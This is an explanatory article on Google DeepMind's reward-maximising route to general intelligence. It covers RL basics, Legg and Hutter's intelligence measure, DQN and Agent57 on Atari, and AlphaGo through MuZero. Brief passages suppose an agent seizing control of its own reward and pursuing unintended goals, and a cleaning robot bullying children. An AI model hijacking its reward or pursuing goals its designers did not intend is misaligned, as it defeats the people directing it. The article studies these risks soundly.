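# Reward-maximising agents as a route to general intelligence: Google DeepMind's research vision and its claim that AGI will be a tool

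## Agents, rewards and the idea of intelligence as achieving goals

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more of a numerical reward. It is also the basis of a long-standing view that a system can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) just by getting better at collecting reward, if the world it acts in is rich enough. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He founded the laboratory as DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. Its researchers have argued for the reward-based view of AGI ever since, and have built several of their best-known programs around it, including the Go player AlphaGo.

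The argument needs only a small vocabulary. It also draws on a definition of intelligence that is older than the laboratory.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

A reinforcement learning problem has two parts. The agent is the system that makes the decisions, and the environment is everything else, including people and the agent's own body if it has one. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal.

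In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The agent observes whether the robot's battery is high or low, and can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot. The robot's motors and sensors, and whatever computes the reward, count as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will.

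The agent's rule for choosing an action from what it has observed is its policy. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy for the robot; so is choosing at random. Learning consists in changing the policy so that the return goes up, where the return is the total reward over time, often with later rewards counted for less. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much less. Suppose the next three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the discount rate is 0.9. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by 0.9 and the third by 0.9 twice:

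0 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.9 × 0.9 × 1) = 0.81

The same sum can be calculated backwards. Just before the last reward the return is 1, one step earlier it is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and one step before that it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each return is the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after it, and many RL algorithms use this relationship. An agent can learn about the opening of a game before the game ends by using its estimate of the return from one position to correct its estimate for the position before it.

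A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a situation or an action. Value can differ from immediate reward, and an agent that looked only at the next reward would miss the difference. Sutton and Barto show this with a grid of 25 squares on which an agent wanders at random, losing 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. One special square gives a reward of 10 but sends the agent to a spot beside the edge, where bumps are likely, so its value is only 8.8. Another gives a reward of 5 and sends the agent to a better place, so its value is 5.3.

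The designer influences the agent mainly through the reward, which Sutton and Barto say should specify what to achieve and leave the agent to find out how. A chess agent, for example, should receive reward only for winning. If it also earned reward for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

### Learning from reward and learning from human data

Large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, get most of their training from existing text, usually written by people. In this stage, called pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training algorithm adjusts it towards the piece that actually came next. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton acknowledge in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that this approach, with some fine-tuning on expert examples and human preferences, has made single models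 remarkably general. They still want agents to learn mainly by acting and receiving rewards.

A chess model trained to predict the moves in human games learns what a person would probably play. An RL agent with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss has to discover which moves win, and it may find moves that no person plays. The predictor is given the right answer for every example, whereas the agent's only feedback is the result, often many moves after the decision that mattered. Because the agent learns nothing about moves it never tries, it must sometimes try moves that look worse than the best it has found. This exploration is acceptable in a game, but much less so where mistakes can do serious harm.

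In his lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton distinguishes kinds of learning by whether they use experience, meaning the sensations and actions of an agent's ordinary dealings with the world. Labelled examples don't count as experience because somebody had to prepare them as special training data. Sutton also quotes an opponent, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who called reward the cherry on top of the cake of intelligence. LeCun meant that prediction supplies most of what a system learns and reward only the finishing touch. Developers can use both in one system by pretraining it and then applying RL, so the dispute is largely about which contributes more to what the system learns.

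### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

One reason to expect reward to be relevant to intelligence in general, and not just to skill at games, comes from work that Legg did with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter before DeepMind existed. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition that would apply to people, animals and machines. They surveyed psychologists' definitions and distilled them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The definition does not mention reasoning, memory or language. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and they do not prescribe which ones an agent must have.

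The definition requires some way of giving the agent a goal. Legg and Hutter use reward, as animal trainers do. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words works with people but hardly at all with dogs. In a narrow sense, a reward-driven agent always has the same goal, which is to get more reward. What it must do to get it depends entirely on the environment, which may reward winning a game or solving a puzzle.

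With that in place they could write the definition as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score of the agent π. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected return in the environment μ, averaged over any randomness in the agent or the environment. Legg and Hutter considered discounting future rewards but decided against it, because any fixed discount rate also determines how far ahead an agent benefits from planning. They imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, and another that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 at every step. The quick agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 steps, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. To avoid choosing a time scale, they include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the undiscounted sum is always finite.

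E is the set of all such environments that a computer program could simulate. They may involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities. Legg and Hutter defend this limit by arguing that no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense.

The remaining part, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight of each environment. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. An agent that earns a reward of 0.9 in a 10-bit environment adds 0.9/1,024, or about 0.0009, to its score. The same reward in a 20-bit environment adds roughly a thousandth of that.

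Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average, and the weighting ensures this.

The formula ranks simple cases intuitively. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its history, weights each by simplicity,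 and takes the action with the highest expected return.

Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. Establishing K for an environment requires knowing that no shorter program describes it, but some of the shorter programs run for ever, and no general procedure can identify which ones. The sum that defines Υ also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter accept this because they meant to supply a definition and leave the tests to later work.

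Legg and Veness (2011) attempted such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, by which time Legg was at DeepMind. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic symbols, used each program as an environment, and discarded those that ran too long. They averaged each agent's rewards, over 10,000 samples in most cases. In runs of 100,000 steps the agents ranked in the expected order, from random action, which scored zero, up to a practical approximation of AIXI that Silver had helped develop. In shorter runs the AIXI approximation no longer ranked first, apparently because its world model, which learns to predict the results of its actions, took longer to train.

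Better sampling cannot fix the measure's dependence on the choice of programming language, which determines the length of each program and therefore its weight. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a language that gives enormous weight to one environment, which behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy and gives no further reward once it deviates. They proved that such choices of language can bring any computable policy arbitrarily close to the highest possible score, and AIXI arbitrarily close to the lowest. Hutter had helped invent the measure, but he and Leike concluded that it is "entirely subjective". The languages in the proof are contrived, and Legg and Veness, who had tried a simple, natural language, had already argued that such a language should give sensible results.

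Other critics object to the preference for simplicity itself. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 or less determine almost the entire score, though nearly all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

These objections weaken Υ as a neutral measure of intelligence, but they do much less damage to the informal definition it formalises, which is what matters for DeepMind's programme. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward can represent goals, then an agent that earns high returns across many environments is intelligent by definition. This does not show that RL is the way to build such an agent. Legg and Hutter place no restriction on the agent's internal workings, and they say explicitly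 that a giant lookup table would qualify if it performed well enough. A pretrained model could also score highly.

They also recognised that a perfect agent that gained control of its reward would give itself the maximum reward at every step and achieve nothing else. They compared this to a person taking drugs.

### Two hypotheses about reward

Two further claims are easy to confuse. Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) is that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward signal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes the reward-is-enough hypothesis, that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise the reward of an agent acting in its environment.

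The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, and the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about which abilities an agent develops by pursuing one of them. Silver and colleagues use the example of a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. The reward hypothesis concerns whether a number can capture everything the household wants from the robot, including that it should not bully the children into tidying up. The reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns whether becoming very good at raising a given number would lead the robot to recognise dirty plates, remember where the pans go, and follow a conversation well enough to foresee the next mess.

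Either claim could hold without the other. Some people regard certain outcomes as impossible to compare, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no reward function can express a goal that treats outcomes this way. The reward hypothesis would then fail for those goals, yet a robot rewarded for cleaning might still learn to talk. Conversely, it might be possible to express every human goal as a reward, while agents that maximise reward never learn language.

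The difference between the reward-is-enough hypothesis and the reward hypothesis matters for safety as well as theory. If the reward-is-enough hypothesis is right, a simple reward could produce very broad abilities. If the reward hypothesis is wrong or hard to apply, an agent could use those abilities to pursue a goal that nobody quite intended.

Hassabis has said publicly that AGI should be a tool. In the ordinary sense of the word, a tool does what its user directs and has no aims of its own. The designer of an RL agent sets the reward and leaves the agent to find the actions, including ones the designer never thought of, which is much of the method's appeal. This raises the question of whether a system built to pursue reward on its own can also be a tool.

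## Atari games learned from the screen and the score

DeepMind first tested reward-driven learning at scale on video games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. An agent could observe the screen, act through the joystick and use the score as its reward. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis said DeepMind chose games because they are self-contained, have clear objectives and let an agent practise safely as often as needed. Before then, he said, researchers had used RL mostly on toy problems such as small grids. Commercial studios had also designed the games for people, so nobody could accuse DeepMind of inventing tasks to suit its algorithm.

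The program was the deep Q-network, or DQN. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a first version that played seven games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in 2015, extended the test to 49 games and made one important change to the method.

### How the deep Q-network learns

A Q-value is the value of taking a particular action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. An agent with perfect Q-values would only need to pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, a method from the 1980s, starts with poor estimates and corrects them through experience. Its simplest form keeps a separate estimate for every situation, which doesn't work for a video game because the same screen rarely comes up twice. DQN instead estimates Q-values with a neural network, which can give similar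 values to similar screens.

The raw screen has 210 × 160 coloured pixels. DQN converts it to grey, reduces it to 84 × 84, and stacks the four most recent frames, since a single frame can't show which way a ball is moving. The network's first layers pick out visual patterns in the stack, and its last layer outputs one Q-value for each joystick action the game allows (between 4 and 18). The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes acts at random to explore. In the 2013 experiments, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames and then stayed there. The network received only the video, the reward, a signal that the game had ended and the list of actions, with no description of what a ball or an enemy was.

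After each action the agent has a reward and a new screen, which it uses to correct its earlier estimate:

target = reward + discount rate × highest Q-value on the next screen

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (target − old estimate)

Suppose the network estimates an action's value at 2.0. The agent takes the action, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a screen where the best action has a value of 3.0. With a discount rate of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, which is 1.97 above the old estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.97 = 2.197. The 3.0 is also an estimate, but the agent actually received the reward of 1, and repeated updates carry its effect back to the estimates for earlier actions.

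A neural network uses the same weights for every screen, so adjusting them to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target for one screen also changes its values for others. This lets the network generalise, but it can also make training unstable. Earlier researchers had found that Q-learning with neural networks could diverge, with the estimates moving further and further from sensible values, and most of the field had turned to simpler methods.

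DQN's first remedy was experience replay. The agent stores each step (the screen, the action, the reward and the next screen) in a memory that covers the last million frames, then trains on small batches drawn at random from that memory. Each step can therefore contribute to many updates, and a batch no longer consists of near-identical consecutive screens. Replay also weakens a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues describe. If the network currently rates moving left as the best action, its newest data come mostly from the left of the screen, which can entrench a bad habit. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely when the researchers switched replay off, and they compare replay to the way the brain's hippocampus reactivates recent experiences during rest.

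The 2015 version added a separate target network. In the 2013 version, the same network produced both the estimate and the target. Consecutive screens look alike, so raising the 2.0 in the example to 2.197 would probably raise the 3.0 too, and the target would move with the estimate. The 2015 agent computes its targets with an older copy of the network, which stays fixed for thousands of updates before a fresh copy replaces it. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) explains that this second network is used to avoid oscillations.

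### From losing at Pong to 49 games

Hassabis recalled that DeepMind began with Pong, the simplest of the games, and that its system could not win a single point for what "felt like six months, maybe it was only two months". It jerked the bat around and lost 21–0 to the game's built-in opponent. The company had raised only a couple of million dollars, which was running out, and Hassabis wondered whether it was 10 or 20 years too early. Then the system won a point, possibly by luck, and soon it was winning whole games. He concluded that once a learning system has made some progress, its builders can usually improve it.

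By 2013 DQN averaged 20 on Pong, where 21 is a perfect score, against −3 for an expert human player. It also beat the human on Breakout, by 168 to 31, and on the racing game Enduro. It did much worse on games that require longer plans, such as the submarine game Seaquest, where it scored 1,705 and the human 28,010. All seven games used the same network design and learning settings, except that the agent chose an action on every third frame in Space Invaders instead of every fourth, because the game's blinking lasers were invisible at the longer interval. To make the same settings work for all the games, the researchers also changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, so the agent could not tell small rewards from large ones.

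For the 2015 paper, DQN trained on each of the 49 games for 200 million frames, which is about 38 days of play at 60 frames a second. It beat previous machine learning methods on 43 games. To compare games with very different scoring systems, the researchers placed each result on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

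By the same formula, the 2013 results for Breakout and Seaquest are about 560% and 6%. In 2015, DQN passed 75% of the tester's level on 29 of the 49 games. On Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced behind it and knocked out bricks from the back. Nobody had programmed this strategy. Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" that could handle a wide variety of challenging tasks from raw pixels. They hoped such technology would one day let a Google app plan a backpacking trip through Europe.

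"Human-level" was a generous description, because the tester was far from the best human player. Toromanoff and colleagues collected world records for 58 Atari games and found that the median record was about 4,400% on the usual scale. When they rescored Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combined six improvements, with the world record as 100%, its median fell from around 200% to 4.2%, and it beat the record on only two games. The comparison is harsh, since record holders may have practised for years and played for hours at a sitting, while the agents' games were limited to 30 minutes. But it shows that an agent could outscore the tester and still be far from mastering a game.

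### Montezuma's Revenge and the problem of rare rewards

On some games DQN learned nothing. The best known is Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a pyramid of rooms full of traps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN still scored 0 after 200 million frames. The first reward is for picking up a key. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder.

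Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, explain the failure by multiplying probabilities. A random player reaches the key only by completing every stage in order by chance. If each of the five stages had a 1 in 14 chance of success, the player would reach the key about once in 540,000 attempts. In the real game, random actions earn a reward about once every half a million steps. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so an agent that must guess correctly between two options 20 times in a row needs about a million tries.

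Until the agent receives a nonzero reward, the update rule's targets are based only on the network's own estimates, so the agent can't learn that a step towards the key is better than a step into a trap. Rewards are much easier to earn in Pong. Random play loses by an average of 20.4 points in a game to 21, so it wins a point about every other game, and the agent can start learning from those points.

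Salimans and Chen, who worked mainly at OpenAI, got around the problem with a recording of a person playing. They started the agent just in front of the key, let it learn the last jump, and then moved the starting point gradually back to the beginning. The agent eventually scored 74,500, slightly more than the person in the recording, but the method depended on a human demonstration and an emulator that could restart from any moment. When the researchers made the controls unreliable by sometimes repeating the previous action, the agent's average score fell to 10,000.

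DeepMind's researchers preferred to reward the agent for finding something new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, added a bonus to the game's own reward that shrinks as a screen becomes familiar:

bonus = 0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

N is roughly the number of times the agent has seen the screen. A new screen earns a bonus of 0.5, and one it has seen 100 times earns about 0.005. Exact screens rarely recur, so the researchers could not simply count them. Instead, they trained a model to estimate how probable each screen was and calculated N from how much that estimate rose after one more sighting. If the estimate barely rises, the screen is already familiar. With the bonus, the agent learned to move through 15 of the 24 rooms on the game's first level within 50 million frames. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

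The agent was still maximising reward, but the game's score was no longer its only reward. People had found that the score gave too little guidance, so they designed a second reward to compensate. Anyone who cites Atari as evidence that a simple reward produces sophisticated behaviour has to account for that help.

### Agent57 and the last of the 57 games

By 2019 researchers had settled on a standard set of 57 Atari games, and the best agents beat the human baseline on a little over 50 of them. They still fell short on games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, which need extensive exploration, and Solaris and Skiing, where the consequences of an action arrive very late. In Skiing the player must pass through every gate on a slope as fast as possible. Each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the only reward comes at the end of the run, so the agent has to work out which of many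 earlier moves lost time.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, March 2020) presented the first deep RL agent to score above the human baseline on all 57 games in the Atari benchmark. The agent builds on DQN and keeps its replay memory, but fills it from many copies of the game running at once. It also has a short-term memory and two novelty bonuses, one for reaching parts of the game it hasn't visited in the current attempt and one for reaching parts it has rarely seen in all its training.

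Agent57's main innovation was to adjust how it learned to suit the game. It learns a family of 32 policies, each with its own weight on novelty and its own discount rate, from 0.99 to 0.9999. The discount rate matters a great deal in Skiing. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps less than a hundredth of 1% of its value at a rate of 0.99, but about 90% at 0.9999. An earlier agent had passed the baseline on Skiing with the higher rate, but using that rate on every game made its learning very unstable. A simple secondary learner, the meta-controller, picks one of Agent57's policies at the start of each attempt, favouring those that have recently produced high game scores. On several games it began with exploratory policies that had lower discount rates and later moved to policies with higher ones.

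The agents needed far more practice than people did. Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but on Skiing it needed 78 billion, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. The human players in the 2013 study had practised each game for about two hours. Later work reduced the amount of play needed, at least on some games. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) scored more on Asterix after 200 million frames than Agent57 had after 90 billion, though on Beam Rider it scored less than a quarter as much as Agent57.

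### What "general" meant

DeepMind presented the result as progress towards AGI. In *Agent57*, the blog post announcing the agent, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) wrote that an agent counts as intelligent if it performs sufficiently well on a sufficiently wide range of tasks, which is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition. They argued that average scores are a poor measure of this because huge scores on easy games can hide total failure on others. MuZero, another DeepMind agent, had a higher average score than Agent57 but did no better than random play on Venture.

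The same learning algorithm worked across the 57 games, but each trained network played only one. MIT Technology Review pointed out at the time that Agent57 could not learn all the games at once and had to retrain for each. Legg and Hutter's measure would allow this, since it lets an agent start from nothing in every environment and learn as it goes. Still, practice on 56 games did not shorten the training for the last one, whereas a person who has played one shooting game already knows something about the next.

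What a network learned could be narrow even within a single game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested DQN and several later agents, though not Agent57, on altered versions of the games they had trained on. Most of the altered versions were easier. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This should help the agents, but they played worse because they had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's bat, which normally follows it. More than 120 people also each tried one of 15 altered games after briefly practising the original. As a group they improved on 13 of the games, while the agents' scores dropped sharply on most. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep RL agents, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the games.

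Blüml and colleagues conclude that reward is not enough without the right built-in assumptions and tests. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the agents had never received reward in the altered games, and watching the opponent's bat worked well in the original Pong. Training on many variants of the game might have removed this shortcut. Either way, a high score in one fixed game is weak evidence that an agent understands it.

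Pretrained models offer a different kind of generality, because a single model can attempt many games without special training. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a study with several authors from Google DeepMind, tested models that can interpret images, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 20 Atari games. The models played from written instructions, and the game paused while they chose their moves. The researchers also ran RL agents on the 16 games for which trained ones were publicly available, each trained on that game alone. These agents came first on 14 of the 16 games, while the pretrained models often misjudged which way objects were moving. The makers of the pretrained models have since released newer ones.

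## From AlphaGo to MuZero: removing human games and then the rules

DQN never looked ahead and did badly at games that need long plans, and Go is such a game. Two players take turns to place black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player has about 250 legal moves on each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, so no computer can examine every continuation. Chess programs stop searching at some depth and score the position with formulas that experts refined over decades, but nobody had found formulas that worked well for Go.

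DeepMind used neural networks to judge the positions instead. By 2019 it had built four programs, each needing less human help than the last. AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself. AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, and MuZero planned its moves without consulting the rules.

### AlphaGo and move 37

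*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo's three training stages. In the first, a policy network learned to predict expert players' moves in 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. It chose the same move as the human in 57% of positions not used in training, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

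In the second stage, a copy of this network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. It received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. Training made it more likely to repeat moves from games it had won and less likely to repeat moves from games it had lost. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations before each move and the network did not look ahead.

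The third stage produced a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same winner. They solved this by having the second-stage network play 30 million games against itself and training the value network on one position from each.

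AlphaGo chose each move by combining the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. It evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of playing the game out to the end using a much faster and cruder policy.

The search worked better when the imitating network proposed the moves than when the stronger second-stage network did. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because people consider a variety of good moves, while RL had trained the stronger network to focus on the single best one. AlphaGo therefore still relied on human games to decide which moves to examine, and self-play contributed mainly through the value network.

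AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first time a program had defeated a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016 a version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

The best-known move of that match was the 37th of the second game, a "shoulder hit" (a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one) on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would not normally consider it. Commentators at first took it for a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win. A program that only imitated people would hardly ever play such a move. AlphaGo's candidate moves came from a network trained to imitate human players, so the choice of this one was presumably due to the search and the value network, which had learned from the results of self-play.

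### The loop in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in *Nature* in 2017, started from random play and trained without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced AlphaGo's separate networks with a single network that gives, for any position, a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 for the expected result. They also dropped the fast play-outs. AlphaZero and MuZero later used the same basic training loop.

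Before each move, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree of continuations until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update the average value of every move on the path. At each step on the way down, the simulation takes the move with the highest score:

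score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far. P, the prior, is the probability the network gave the move before any search. N is the number of earlier simulations that took the move, and the total is N summed over all the moves available in that position. The constant c controls how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and there are two moves. Move A has a value of 0.5, a prior of 0.2 and 30 visits, and move B has a value of 0.4, a prior of 0.6 and 6 visits. The total is 36 visits, whose square root is 6:

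A: 0.5 + 0.2 × 6 / 31 ≈ 0.54

B: 0.4 + 0.6 × 6 / 7 ≈ 0.91

The next simulation tries B, even though A has done better so far, because the network rated B as promising and the search has rarely visited it. B's bonus shrinks with every visit. If B's value stayed at 0.4, the search would keep choosing it until it also had 30 visits, and would then return to A.

When the simulations finish, the search gives each move a probability equal to its share of the visits. These probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's initial probabilities did. In self-play, the program picks each of its first 30 moves at random in proportion to the visits, which keeps the games varied, and after that plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the network's initial probabilities at the start of each search so that any legal move might be tried.

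At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. The program then has three things for each position: the board, the search probabilities π, and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's value v and its move probabilities p to reduce a loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

The sum runs over all moves a. The first term is smallest when the value matches the actual result, and the second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The penalty makes the network less likely to memorise particular positions.

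For example, suppose the network gave two moves a probability of 50% each and estimated the value at 0.2. The search then split its visits 80–20 between the moves, and the player won. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is about 0.69, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.50 if the network also gave the moves 80% and 20%.

The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better probabilities to learn from. Reward affects the choice of moves only indirectly, because game results train the value, the value guides the search, and the search trains the move probabilities. At the start of training, both of the network's outputs are meaningless, and the only reliable information comes from the scores of finished games.

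### What AlphaGo Zero gained without human games

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. It used 4 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, while its opponent used 48. A second AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep, trained for 40 days and played 29 million games.

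The researchers also trained an identical network on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, who later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, wrote in a commentary that systems based on RL "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise" (quoted in Axios, 2017, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*).

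The 100–0 score overstates the benefit of giving up human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better-designed network. In separate tests, Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and that merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. A lead of 200 Elo points means roughly a 75% chance of winning. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and the Lee Sedol version 3,739, so network design could account for much of the 1,446-point gap.

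AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it began with human games and kept some hand-built features. It had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 and was rated 327 points higher. Starting without human games did no lasting harm and probably helped, though the hand-built features may explain part of the difference.

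### AlphaZero and one method for three games

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some features specific to Go. A Go position means the same after a rotation or reflection, so the researchers had turned each training position into eight. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction and castling differs between kingside and queenside. Chess and shogi games can also end in draws. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) stopped using symmetry and trained the network to predict the expected result, counting a draw as 0.

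They used the same settings for all three games, apart from the amount of exploration noise, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. They trained a separate network for each game, using 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and 64 to train the network. AlphaZero then played 100 games against a leading program in each, with a minute per move:

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
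|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after 4 hours of training, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, in under 2. Training this quickly took an enormous number of chips. The chess match was also played on unequal hardware, with AlphaZero on 4 TPUs and Stockfish on 64 ordinary processor threads. But AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, relying on its network to pick the ones worth examining.

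*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. As with DQN on Atari, the learning method was general, but each trained network played only one game. Silver and his co-authors later used AlphaZero to argue for the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

### MuZero and the learned world model

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game as a simulator, to work out the position after each imagined move, list the moves available there, and recognise when the game was over. Most problems outside board games come with no such simulator. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) therefore had MuZero learn a world model and search inside that.

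The model has three parts. The first turns recent observations, such as a board position or a series of Atari frames, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third takes any hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. To look four moves ahead, MuZero applies the second part four times, without producing a picture of the board.

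For training, the researchers took a stretch of recorded play, gave the model the first observations and then the next five actions, and compared its predictions with what had happened:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + a small penalty on large weights

The sum covers the starting point and the five steps after it. At each step, the predicted reward should match the actual reward, and the predicted move probabilities should match those of the search. In board games, the predicted value should match the final result. In Atari, where games are much longer, its target is the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that, much as DQN's targets combined a real reward with an estimate.

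MuZero's loss doesn't require the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen. Earlier world models were often trained to predict every pixel, and used much of their capacity on details that didn't affect the decision. MuZero's model can ignore a decorative background if it never affects the rewards, the values or the choice of moves.

MuZero slightly surpassed AlphaZero at Go and matched it at chess and shogi. Across the 57 Atari games, its median human-normalised score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best previous agent. It beat R2D2 on 42 of the games.

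The claim that MuZero played without knowing the rules needs some qualification. It had no rules to consult when it looked ahead, but in the actual game it was given the list of legal moves for each position and told who had won, without an explanation of either. Its designers also took account of the rules of chess, giving the network the last 100 positions instead of the 8 that AlphaZero received so that it could predict draws correctly.

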